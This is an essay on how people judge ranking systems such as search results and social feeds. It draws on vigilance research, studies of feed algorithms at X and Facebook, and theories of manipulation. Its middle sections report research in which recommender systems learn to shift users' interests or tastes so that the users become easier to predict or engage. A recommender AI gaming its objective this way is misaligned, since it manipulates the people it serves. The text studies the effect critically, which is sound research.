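# Epistemic vigilance toward ranking systems and other optimizers that do not look like agents

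## What is epistemic vigilance, and what sets it off?

Epistemic vigilance is the set of mental checks people use to avoid being misinformed by others. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010), the classic statement of the idea, draws on philosophy, linguistics, psychology and the social sciences, and focuses mainly on one person talking to another. The listener considers, usually without being aware of it, whether the speaker knows the subject and is honest, and whether the claim itself is believable.

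Much of what people read now reaches them through ranking systems, which are software that determines which items a person sees and in what order, as in search results, feeds and shop listings. Such software is usually an optimizer, meaning a system that selects its outputs because they score well on some measure. Its objective is the measure its makers tune it to raise, such as predicted clicks, sales, or the satisfaction that users report. According to *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, a replication of an experiment on slanted search pages, search algorithms always filter the available material, order what remains, and customize both steps to the user. None of this looks like a person talking, so whether people become vigilant toward it depends on what triggers their vigilance.

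### Why listeners check

The theory starts from the premise that speaking and listening both take effort, which neither party will keep making without some return. The listener gains true and relevant information. The speaker gains an effect on the listener, and does best by choosing whatever information produces that effect, true or false. A speaker's incompetence is a smaller danger to the listener than divergent interests, because other people are wrong about as often as the listener is and know things the listener does not. Unchecked deception could cancel the listener's gains or turn them into losses, and listeners would then do better to stop listening. Since people still listen, Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners adjust their trust well enough for both sides to benefit. Critics have challenged this inference from the survival of communication to the existence of a working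 filter.

Sperber and colleagues treat vigilance as the opposite of blind trust, so a person can be vigilant and trusting at once, without feeling suspicious. They compare it to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians stroll without worry, trusting one another not to collide, yet each tracks the others' paths and watches for absent-minded or aggressive walkers. This monitoring is usually too slight to notice, but it increases when something looks wrong. Pedestrians can trust one another because they all do this.

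### Who is speaking, and what they claim

Some of the checks concern the source. A reliable informant must be competent, meaning they have genuine information, and benevolent, meaning they intend to share it with this audience. Both qualities can vary with the topic and the occasion. In the paper's example, one can trust Joan about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. An informant can lack benevolence through indifference as well as malice, and indifference is the closer parallel to software, because an objective such as predicted clicks contains no term for truth.

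Judging each informant on each topic takes a lot of effort, so people also rely on quick general impressions. In an experiment by Willis and Todorov that Sperber and colleagues cite, people rated strangers' faces after seeing a photograph for a tenth of a second. Their ratings correlated with ratings made without a time limit at 0.73 for trustworthiness and 0.52 for competence. Three-year-olds already prefer informants who have been kind and accurate, and by age four many children can predict that a dishonest informant will say something false.

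Listeners also check the content of a claim, whoever makes it. Suppose Lucy mentions that Gil is 22, and the listener had believed that Gil was a doctor. Medical training takes years, so either Lucy is wrong or Gil is not a doctor. Sperber and colleagues argue that this kind of check takes little effort, because understanding a remark already brings the relevant beliefs to mind, and the listener notices any conflict as a by-product. A speaker who expects resistance can offer reasons, which the listener can judge without having to trust the speaker.

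### The trigger

To understand a remark, a listener has to interpret it as if it were going to be worth believing. Sperber and colleagues call this a tentative stance of trust, which becomes acceptance only if the listener, while being vigilant, finds no reason for doubt. They say the same communicative acts trigger both comprehension and vigilance. A communicative act, in their sense, is overt, meaning that the speaker intends to inform the audience of something and intends the audience to recognise that intention. A speaker who asserts something also commits to its truth, so the listener can hold the speaker to it. Checking for deception also requires the listener to attribute beliefs and intentions to a speaker, as in "she believes it is false but wants me to believe it".

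The pages in a ranked list contain assertions, so a reader may well wonder about the people who wrote them. But the order of the pages is not an assertion by whatever ranked them. If the trigger works as described, a search page could lead a reader to check ten authors but not the process that selected them. This inference from the theory still needs testing, but it is the reason to suspect that people question a ranking less than they would question a person who steered them in the same direction.

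One reply is that users perceive an assertion anyway. Narayanan and De Cremer (2022), in *"Google Told Me So!" On the Bent Testimony of Search Engine Algorithms*, imagine Betty asking her friend Ashish whether climate change is real. Ashish silently hands her a pile of articles with the most useful on top. Betty reads the first few and forms new beliefs, which his ordering has shaped even though he has asserted nothing about the climate. A search engine does the same for anyone who clicks only the top links. People then say "Google told me", as though the top result were the engine's own answer. Narayanan and De Cremer call this "bent testimony", a term they take from the philosopher Regina Rini for cases in which people treat something as testimony although it is unclear whether anyone has testified. Habgood-Coote, in *Search Engines, White Ignorance, and the Social Epistemology of Technology*,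 rejects the comparison and classes search engines as systems that sort information.

For vigilance, what users do matters more than the philosophical label. If Betty treats the top link as something she was told, that might trigger her vigilance after all. But the behaviour that Narayanan and De Cremer cite, such as rarely looking past the first few links and trusting Google by default, is evidence only that users accept rankings as they accept testimony. It is as consistent with users not questioning rankings at all as with their questioning them the way they would question a speaker.

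Near the end of their paper, Sperber and colleagues turn to search as an awkward case. They write that people use Google as an "epistemic assessment engine", whose ranked list implicitly represents how relevant and reliable each document is. They describe one ranking method, which counts each link to a page as a small vote of confidence and gives more weight to links from sites that are themselves heavily linked. They ask why people rely on the ranking while knowing little or nothing about how it works.

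They give two replies. People adopted the technology because they saw it succeed, as they would any other tool. And their reliance is tentative, since they look first at the highly ranked pages but then, presumably, apply ordinary vigilance to what they find there. The authors put that second reply as a question and leave both to future research. (One of them, Christophe Heintz, had already written separately about search engines as systems of assessment.)

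Both replies are partly right, but each covers less than it seems to. Observed success is evidence that a search engine can find pages that answer the query, but it is little evidence of whose interests the ranking serves, because users don't see the better pages that were left out. Checking the pages one opens has a similar limit, which Sperber and colleagues describe in another context. Agreement among several sources is a good reason for belief only if the sources are independent. People tend to notice a lack of independence when it is blatant, as it often is face to face, but miss it on a larger scale, where Sperber and colleagues call vigilance "short-sighted". The top results of a search have all passed through one selection process, and according to Narayanan and De Cremer they often resemble one another. A reader who compares the first three pages and finds that they agree still hasn't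 checked the process that selected them.

### Do people have such a filter?

All of this assumes that people are vigilant in the first place. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert had argued two decades earlier that people believe whatever they understand and reject it afterwards if they have the time and attention. He traced this idea to Spinoza and contrasted it with Descartes's view that people first consider a claim neutrally and then judge it. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, tested the two views with a fake vocabulary lesson. Thirty-five students read statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor", supposedly about words of the Hopi language, and after most of them the screen showed the word "true" or "false". On some trials a tone sounded just after that word, and the student had to press a button at once. The interruption should have harmed memory for true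 and false statements alike if Descartes was right, but if Spinoza was right, it should have made students mistake false statements for true ones without affecting their memory for true statements.

| | Uninterrupted | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| True statements correctly identified | 55% | 58% |
| False statements correctly identified | 55% | 35% |
| False statements mistaken for true | 21% | 33% |
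| True statements mistaken for false | 22% | 17% |

The pattern fits Spinoza's account. When the students misjudged statements they had never seen, they more often called them false than true, so they were not simply guessing "true" when in doubt. *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993) then used more realistic material, crime reports containing statements labelled as false. Read the Sequences, a website of essays on reasoning, reports the prison terms that readers recommended. Undistracted readers recommended 6.03 years when the false statements excused the crime and 7.03 when they made it look worse. Readers who also had to watch a stream of digits for the number five recommended 5.83 years when the false statements excused the crime and nearly twice that when they made it look worse.

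Sperber and colleagues answer that checking takes effort, which people don't spend on claims that have no bearing on anything. Nothing follows from learning that a twyrin is not a doctor. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran a similar experiment in 2005 with statements whose falsity would tell the reader something, such as "Patrick is a good father", automatic acceptance disappeared. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann, in *You Don't Have to Believe*, likewise point out that most of the evidence for Gilbert's model comes from experiments that used invented facts. The idea that people trust by default and check when circumstances call for it also has a logical gap, since they would already need some monitoring to recognise those circumstances.

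The answer is stronger against the vocabulary lesson than against the crime reports, where the false statements were clearly relevant to the prison sentence. The basic asymmetry also keeps recurring. In the experiments in *Processing of veracity cues* (2025), people again mistook information labelled false for true more often than the reverse. One reasonable reading is that people do not accept information automatically, but when distracted they forget a "false" label more easily than a "true" one. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (2026) applies Gilbert's model to the web on the grounds that time pressure and divided attention are normal there. Even so, distraction is a poor explanation of any special weakness toward rankings, because a distracted person would be just as likely to believe a salesman.

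Michaelian (2013), in *The Evolution of Testimony*, accepts that people monitor one another to some extent but denies that this helps them much. Across many experiments, people distinguish lies from truths correctly about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The signs they look for are mostly worthless. People in 75 countries commonly said that liars look away, but of 46 studies that measured it, 35 found no link between gaze and honesty, five found that liars averted their eyes more, and six found that truth-tellers did. Michaelian suggests that the small margin above chance comes from a few very bad liars whom nearly everyone catches. On this account, communication stays reliable mainly because most people are honest most of the time. Lying is hard because the liar has to keep a story coherent, hold back the truth and watch the listener's face. It also feels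 bad, and a reputation for it is damaging. Listeners can therefore accept what they are told by default and look harder only when a speaker behaves oddly.

*Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (Sperber, 2013), a reply, reversed the explanation, arguing that speakers are honest largely because listeners would catch them if they weren't. The dispute is partly about what counts as vigilance. Michaelian includes only detection at the moment of speaking, and treats later discovery, from physical evidence or third parties, as ordinary sensitivity to evidence. But later discovery is what makes a bad reputation possible, and anyone who counts it as vigilance will find vigilance much more common.

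Michaelian's account is worrying for ranking systems because it attributes listeners' protection to restraints on the speaker rather than to their own vigilance, and software has almost none of those restraints. Mental effort and shame do not restrain a program that ranks the profitable item above the better one. Reputation can restrain the company that runs it, but only if users find out, and a results page looks the same whatever its objective, with no signs of nervousness to notice.

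*An Idle and Most False Imposition*, by Shieber, makes the most sweeping attack. It grants that people are vigilant but denies that their vigilance is epistemic, that is, reliably responsive to truth. Shieber reconstructs the 2010 argument as follows: people are vigilant; vigilance would be unreasonable if it served no purpose; it is reasonable, so it serves one; and the only purpose it could serve is epistemic. He rejects the last premise. He cites evidence on competence as well as the evidence on lies: adults and even children who judged politicians' competence from photographs alone predicted election results with over 70 per cent accuracy, although faces are no guide to intelligence. People do judge rank well. When observers saw candid photographs of pairs of employees, their judgements of who was senior correlated with the facts at 0.60 to 0.71. Shieber therefore proposes "Machiavellian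 vigilance", an evolved habit of tracking other people's status and protecting one's own.

This shows that people judge strangers badly by their looks and manner, and Sperber and colleagues had already largely conceded that people are bad at spotting lies this way. It mostly doesn't count against the other checks. Four-year-olds trust a puppet they have seen give right answers over one they have seen give strange ones, and people can notice the clash between Gil's age and his profession without looking at anyone's face. (Hugo Mercier, who also co-wrote the 2010 paper, later argued in a book that people are far from gullible.) But if Shieber is even partly right, people would also be much less watchful than usual toward a search page because it is nobody's rival and has no social rank.

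### Four ways to lower one's guard

The claim that people "lower their guard" toward software conflates several failures, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. A woman with back pain, for example, might look for a remedy in an online shop that ranks products to raise its profit margin. For each failure, the comparison is with a shop assistant who leads her to the same products.

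She may not notice the influence. She sees forty products, picks one of the first three, and would explain the choice by its ingredients or price. She doesn't realize that the order affected her choice, so it doesn't occur to her to question its source. With the assistant, she would at least know that someone had made a suggestion. Researchers can test for this by slanting a list and asking people afterwards whether they noticed anything unusual about it.

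She may notice the order but suspect no motive behind it. She reads "Recommended" at the top of the page as a fact about the products, whereas the assistant's recommendation would make her think of commission. She has failed to check benevolence, which persuasion knowledge (what people know about persuaders' motives and tactics) would normally help her do. She could make this mistake even if she were entirely right about how well the software sorts products.

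She may overrate its competence, perhaps by assuming that a computer has compared all forty remedies on their merits when it has only compared their profit margins and sales. But following software more readily than a person is not a mistake if the software is the better judge, so researchers have to establish how good the advice was before they can call the trust excessive.

Or she may check the content less, skimming claims on the top-ranked bottle that she would have questioned if the shop assistant had read them aloud. This can happen even when she has noticed the ranking and knows the shop wants her money, because reading forty labels takes an evening. To detect it, an experimenter has to hold the claims constant, vary only how they reach her, and see whether she catches the false ones.

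## How can a ranking system steer people when nobody means it to?

Each time someone opens a social media feed, the software selects a few dozen posts from thousands. On large platforms, it typically predicts how likely the user is to react to each post in various ways, multiplies each probability by a weight the company has set for that reaction, and ranks the posts by their totals. X, formerly Twitter, publishes code for its main feed and describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements, such as likes, replies and shares.

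### From predicted reactions to an order

Suppose the model predicts two reactions to two posts. Post A is a photo of a dog, and post B insults a political party.

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the user likes it | 10% | 4% |
| Chance that the user replies | 1% | 3% |
| Score if a like and a reply each have weight 1 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Score if a like has weight 1 and a reply 10 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

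The dog post ranks first when likes and replies have equal weight, but the insult ranks first once a reply counts for more than three likes. The user and the posts stay the same. An engineer who raises the weight on replies, perhaps hoping for more conversation, also shows this user more political insults, although nothing in the formula refers to politics or insults.

The real weights are at least this lopsided. When Twitter first released its code in 2023, CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* cited a reading by Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, in which a like counted as half a retweet and a reply as 27 retweets, so one reply equaled 54 likes. Companies often adjust such weights. X added its working weights to the public code on 13 August 2026, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report. *A Like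 Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of that release, counts about sixty predictions for every post. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, and copying the post's link 20.

These weights multiply predictions about one viewer, but people easily mistake them for a tally of what other users have done. A report to the moderators had a weight of minus 234, which led to a popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes, although the formula doesn't count reports. If the model gives a particular viewer a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting post B, that takes 0.234 off the post's score for that viewer, while the likes and replies in the table would add only 0.17 at X's weights. That viewer would probably never see the post, while another might find it at the top.

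Designers then adjust the sums by hand. In the August code, a second post by the same author kept 62.5 per cent of its score, and posts from accounts the user didn't follow kept 75 per cent. Designers choose such rules deliberately, but even they can't easily foresee the rules' combined effect on what a given person reads.

### When changing the user raises the score

So far the software has only matched posts to the user as she is. But it learns from her reactions, and the posts it shows her may change how she reacts. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender graded on how accurately it predicts clicks. Its grade improves if it predicts better, but also if the articles it shows make its users more predictable, by narrowing their interests or driving the less predictable users away. Auto-induced distributional shift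 is their term for any change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. Some of these changes are welcome, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts. The recommender is a problem because a grade for accuracy rewards better predictions and more predictable users equally.

To find out when a program takes the unwanted route, Krueger and colleagues built a very small test. The program repeatedly guesses two numbers that vary randomly around zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But guessing above 0.5 for the second number stops the first number from varying in the next round, which makes it easy to guess. A program trained in the standard way, which adjusts each guess to reduce that guess's own error, passed the test because nothing in this training connects a bad guess now with an easier round later.

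The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many programs side by side and periodically overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often failed. Those that happened to guess high had easier numbers afterwards, so they did well at the next comparison and were copied. The measure of success had not changed, and the trick could spread without any program representing it.

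They also simulated a news site where every top article raised readers' interest in its topic and satisfied readers came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, and readers' interests changed faster and further. Among recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate, those trained this way also changed readers' interests more than equally accurate ones trained without it. Rotating the learners among separate copies of the environment had worked as a remedy in the small tests, but it did not work here.

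Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders trained to maximize long-term engagement. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them, so a recommender can gain by moving people toward those tastes, an effect called induced preference shift. In the study's simulation, users all began with similar tastes and, following an assumption from an economic model, drifted toward whatever tastes they expected the site to satisfy. The researchers also made users with certain tastes choose less randomly, which made those users easier to engage.

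The long-term recommender moved simulated users away from their starting tastes and toward a similar set of new ones. A short-sighted recommender, which maximized only the next reaction, moved them in the same direction but less far. The long-term recommender scored higher on users' current tastes (7.49 against 5.71) but lower on their starting tastes (−0.08 against 1.99), so users were highly engaged by content they would originally have found worthless. When Carroll and colleagues added a penalty for moving users away from their initial tastes and from those they would have developed under random recommendations, the long-term recommender's score on current tastes fell to 5.28 and its score on starting tastes rose to 6.21.

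Both papers show what an optimizer can learn to do in a simulation where changing the users is possible and increases its reward. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge choosing such a setting, and wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much of this happens in practice. Engineers at YouTube and Meta have worked on long-term training of this kind, and companies routinely run A/B tests, in which they try different rankings on different groups of users and keep the one that performs best. Like population-based training, an A/B test keeps the winner regardless of why it won. These practices make the effect plausible on real platforms. The field experiments on feeds test whether a ranking changes what people see, feel and believe, which could happen even if no system had ever learned to change its users, so they do not test for this effect.

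### What happens on real feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested a natural defence of engagement ranking, that people engage with what they want, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they collected tweets for 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they took the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

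The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the tweets users would otherwise have seen, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings spread), and more hostility toward the other political side, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about that side, by 0.17. When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, users rated the ranked selection slightly higher overall, by 0.06, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. Twitter's internal tests had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, so it was succeeding by the company's measure while selecting political tweets that users said they wanted less.

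Ranking posts by what users say they want doesn't remove the side effects. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the same tweets this way, the feed became less angry and less partisan. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and attacks on the other side remained about as common as in Twitter's ranking. A more recent study of X in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* also found that the feed prioritized engagement. According to 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* (2026), the feed showed more provocative posts to self-described Democrats, and the reasons are still unclear.

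Milli and colleagues measured feelings immediately after each tweet, which gives little evidence of whether those feelings last. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, followed 1,256 American users of X for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that could re-sort their feeds as they read. A language model marked political posts that expressed several of eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity or support for undemocratic practices. After three days with unchanged feeds, the extension moved these posts down for some users and inserted more of them for others, while control groups kept their original feeds.

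Users who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer toward the opposing party than their control group on a scale from 0 to 100, and users who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. The margins of error are wide, and the first effect could be as small as 0.15 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. When asked afterwards whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74 per cent said they had noticed nothing, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. Laboratory experiments with slanted search results also raise the issue of unnoticed influence.

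The steering in this experiment was deliberate. The experiment shows that the order of a feed can change people's feelings, but not that X's own objective makes those feelings more hostile. The evidence on that is mixed. Users engaged more with political posts than with other posts, so ranking by engagement probably shows them more politics, and some more hostility with it. But among political posts, the hostile ones got no more engagement than the moderate ones.

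The largest effort to test a platform's own ranking found no detectable effect on users' political attitudes or polarization. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta during the 2020 American election to move consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranking to a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users then spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political and more untrustworthy content on both platforms, though less uncivil content on Facebook.

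Taking a feed ranking away may not undo what it has already done. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer this explanation in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, as an alternative to concluding that rankings don't matter much for politics. In the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. This switched the ranking on for some users and off for others. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between those who switched and similar users who stayed on their original feed.

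| | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second are. The ranking promoted conservative posts and demoted those from traditional media. Users who saw more conservative activists began to follow them and kept following them after the ranking was removed, so the activists' posts still appeared in their chronological feeds. This would explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect, since their participants were already using ranked feeds when the study began.

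The explanation is persuasive but incomplete. Users had chosen their original feed, and the 24 per cent who had left X's default for the chronological feed may be more or less easily swayed by a feed than everyone else. X in 2023 was also a different platform from Facebook in 2020. Opinions on current issues changed, but party identification and hostility toward the other party did not. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a deployed ranking can shift political opinions, and it means that finding no effect after switching a ranking off doesn't prove that the ranking never had any influence.

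### Whose interests shape the order?

A listener has one set of motives to consider when judging an ordinary persuader, but a ranked feed reflects the company's interests, the objective the software was trained on, and the interests of everyone who writes posts to rank well.

The company wants subscribers and attention it can sell to advertisers, and it can build these interests directly into its code. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* describes how the 2023 code boosted people who paid for a subscription. In the 2026 code, a final step rearranges the already ranked posts so that advertisements appear only beside suitable content. The subscriber boost is plainly intentional, and a user who learned of it could judge it as she would a shop assistant's commission.

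The political tilt that Gauthier and colleagues measured is harder to attribute. An earlier study that they cite found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, under different owners, so a tilt can appear without an owner who is known to want it. That doesn't rule out intention in 2023, when X belonged to Elon Musk, who publicly endorsed Trump about a year after the experiment.

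Training can move software in a direction its makers don't want, even though software has no interests in the way a company does. This happened when Krueger and colleagues' programs learned to make their own task easier. A company may be as surprised as anyone by what raises the score, which is one reason it could have trouble stating accurately what its ranking favours.

Writers adapt to whatever the ranking rewards. Houghton (2026), in *X Opens Algorithm*, advises musicians and marketers on how native video, "reply loops" and penalties for links affect their reach on X. The company then tries to counter these tactics. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, reads a later release of the code as denying posts that fish for replies the points they would get for predicted replies, but could not confirm that the measure was fully switched on.

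Because of this contest, the field experiments that compare ranked and chronological feeds could understate how much engagement ranking has changed what people read. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people doesn't change what writers post, and writers have spent years learning which posts rank well. Milli and colleagues point out that even the chronological feed then contains posts written for the ranked one.

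The writer of post B wanted replies and knew that insults get them. The model correctly predicted that this user might reply. An engineer had given replies a high weight because people who converse tend to return. If the user comes away with a lower opinion of the other party, all three contributed, perhaps without anyone intending it. A reader who is suspicious only of the writer overlooks the roles of the model and the engineer.

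### Can there be manipulation without a manipulator?

Whether to call this manipulation depends on whether manipulation requires intention. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as intentionally and covertly steering someone's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. On their account, manipulation is wrong because it takes over a choice that the person believes is their own. By this definition, a company that studies when its users are tired and times its offers accordingly is manipulating them, but a ranking that makes users angrier as an unforeseen by-product of counting replies is not, however much harm it does.

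Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022), argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. A guilt trip can work even when its target sees exactly what is happening. Klenk thinks manipulators share a kind of carelessness: they choose a method because it is effective, not because it shows the other person good reasons. This comes close to the indifference that Sperber and colleagues count as a failure of benevolence, and it describes a ranking tuned for replies rather well. The idea applies most easily to the company behind the ranking, which has aims and can be careless in pursuing them. Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson, in *Manipulative Machines* (2022), consider the software itself and question whether manipulation requires intention at all.

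There are good reasons to count influence as manipulation only when it is intended. Calling someone manipulative is an accusation, which makes sense only if they could have acted otherwise. Without the requirement of intention, anything that influences people other than by giving them reasons could also count as manipulation, even hot weather that makes them irritable. But the requirement may reward ignorance, since a company could avoid the charge by never finding out how its ranking affects people.

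Unlike the weather, a feed is shaped partly by its effect on people. It puts certain posts first because similar posts have drawn reactions before. Krueger and colleagues' vocabulary describes this fairly precisely without referring to a mind. An incentive is present when some behaviour would improve the system's score, and the system pursues it when it behaves that way. A researcher can test whether training has revealed the incentive to the system, at least in a simple environment, by checking whether the behaviour appears more often than chance would produce.

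This standard supports a less sweeping verdict on real feeds than critics of social media might expect. An engagement ranking clearly selects posts because they provoke reactions. It is less clear that it selects them because they make people hostile, since Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones. The hostility may be a side effect of promoting political posts, which would make it more like pollution than manipulation. The clearest case of manipulation without a manipulator would be a system that changes people's tastes because changed people are easier to please, but the evidence for this so far comes from simulations.

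The company's position changes once it knows what its ranking system does to users. Suppose its own tests show that a weight makes users angrier, and it keeps the weight because they also stay longer, which brings in revenue. It may still not want them angry, but it has chosen a ranking that it knows makes them angrier. Under Klenk's account, that is enough for manipulation. Under Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's, it depends on whether knowingly accepting an effect counts as intending it, which philosophers and courts have long debated.

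## What makes people see an agent behind an influence?

Someone who reads an insulting post can easily suspect its writer, who has a name and usually a photograph. To suspect the ranking as well, she first has to see it as something that pursues a goal. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied what prompts people to do this. Many of the prompts are agency cues, which are perceptible features, such as a face, a voice or self-started movement, that lead people to treat something as having goals. Most of these cues come from bodies and how they move, so a list of links has few of them. But people also infer goals from how events turn out, and sometimes from a choice that someone has silently made for them.

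### Shapes, faces and jumping balls

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed 34 students a short film in which two triangles and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap like a door. They asked only what had happened. All but one of the students saw living things, usually people, and 19 told a connected story, typically about two men fighting over a girl, who hides indoors. The remaining student used almost entirely geometrical terms, but even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. When another 36 students had to describe the shapes as people, 35 called the large triangle aggressive, a bully or something similar. The shapes had no faces, and the students saw a fight because the triangles collided and an alliance because the small triangle and the disc came and went together.

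Twelve-month-old babies tend to look where another person turns to look. Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998), in *Whose gaze will infants follow?*, used this habit to find out what babies treat as having a gaze. They showed babies a brown, furry, dog-sized lump, with or without a face. For a minute, some lumps beeped and flashed in response to the baby's sounds and movements. Others beeped and flashed just as much, but regardless of what the baby did. The lump then turned to one side. The table shows how many more times, on average, babies looked in that direction than in the other.

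| What the baby faced | Extra looks in the direction of the turn |
|---|---|
| A responsive human stranger | 1.62 |
| A responsive lump with a face | 1.54 |
| A responsive lump without a face | 1.35 |
| An unresponsive lump with a face | 1.18 |
| An unresponsive lump without a face | −0.46 (no different from chance) |

Babies followed the lump's gaze if it had a face or was responsive. Self-started movement was not enough, since the faceless, unresponsive lump also turned by itself. Beier and Carey (2013) note that the babies had no earlier history with the object, so they could judge it only by its features and behaviour. Adults made the same distinction. When they watched an experimenter interact with the lump, they explained its turning with remarks such as "Maybe it wanted me to talk to it", except when it had no face and didn't respond. Most then described a brown thing that made noise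 and turned. Johnson and colleagues leave open whether babies who follow a gaze are attributing a mind.

Babies can also recognise a goal in something that has no face and never responds to them. *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues, 1995) began a series of experiments that Csibra, a member of the team, later reviewed in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (2003). Babies watched an animated ball jump over a barrier to reach another ball. The experimenters removed the barrier once the babies were used to this. At nine and twelve months, babies then looked longer when the ball kept jumping than when it went straight across. This suggests that they had not expected the jump, even though it was the movement they had seen before. The difference disappeared if the barrier had stood behind the ball from the start, so that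 jumping had never served a purpose.

Csibra argues that a baby sees a goal in a ball's movement when, given the surroundings, the movement is an efficient way to reach the place where the ball ends up. The baby doesn't need any idea of beliefs or desires to do this. Csibra also argues that, in the first year, this ability works independently of how babies understand gaze and pointing, which direct attention to something. If adults keep the two even partly separate, a user could recognise that a feed is directed at a goal without feeling that anyone is telling her anything. Sperber and colleagues tie vigilance to acts of communication, so recognising the goal might not be enough to make her vigilant.

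### An over-sensitive detector?

Around 2000, the psychologist Justin Barrett proposed that people detect agents too readily, through a mechanism he called the hyperactive agency detection device. Mistaking the wind for a predator wastes a little energy, but failing to notice a predator can be fatal, so evolution would favour false alarms. Barrett suggested that these false alarms help to explain belief in gods and spirits. If people had such a device, they might be expected to see too many agents behind the influences on them, and there would be less reason to worry that they overlook a ranking.

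Experiments mostly count against the hypothesis that fear makes people detect agents that aren't there. Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019), in *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device*, tried to frighten 233 people in six experiments with threatening pictures, horror music or a dark basement in virtual reality. Participants had to pick out a walking figure among moving dots, detect a voice in noise, or judge whether shapes were moving intentionally. Fear did not increase false detections. In the tasks with figures and voices, participants generally leaned toward answering that nobody was there. Maij and colleagues describe their threats as weak to moderate, so the hypothesis could still hold for people in real danger.

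People's expectations seem to matter more. In *I see moving people*, Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026) showed 74 people animations of moving dots. Half the animations contained a walking figure, but the researchers told some participants that 75 per cent did and told others 25 per cent. As the researchers added dots to hide the figure, people leaned further toward answering "no". But those who expected many walkers answered "yes" more often than those who expected few, and the gap was widest when the figure was hardest to see. Participants who guessed the experiment's purpose showed no such effect.

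Willard and Russell-Wilks (2025), in *Belief as explanation*, conclude that Barrett's hypothesis has gained no supporting evidence in almost thirty years. Atkinson defended it in 2024, arguing that critics have confused a claim about how religion began with one about how existing beliefs persist. Willard and Russell-Wilks reply that both claims need a bias toward over-detection, which nobody has shown.

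They also object to using the 1944 film as evidence for the hypothesis. Heider and Simmel had moved the shapes to look like agents, and the students described the scene they thought the film-makers were trying to portray. On this reading, the students detected the film-makers' minds. This reading is more encouraging for anyone who hopes that users can recognise a company behind a ranking, because it means people can look past what they see to whoever arranged it.

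These experiments remove a reason for assuming that people are suspicious by default. When the signs are unclear, people tend to conclude that no agent is present unless they already expect one. However, spotting a walker among dots is very different from spotting a commercial motive in a list of products.

### Why adults attribute minds to things

Adults attribute thoughts and wishes even to the weather, which has no bodily features. The psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo offer three reasons in *On seeing human* (2007). The thing may remind people of humans, so they apply what they know about humans to it. They may want to understand and predict what it does, or they may want company. The first reason covers most of the cues that babies respond to, and according to Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, eyes or a voice can be enough to trigger this response in adults. The other two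 depend more on the observer's needs than on what the thing looks like.

People most want to understand something when it behaves unpredictably. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues tested this in 2010 and found that people attributed more of a mind to gadgets described as unpredictable. Chicago Booth reports that thinking about objects activated the same parts of the brain as thinking about other people's mental states. In a later chapter, *Making meaning by seeing human*, Waytz connects this tendency to a broader desire for control, predictability and understanding, which Robert White described in 1959.

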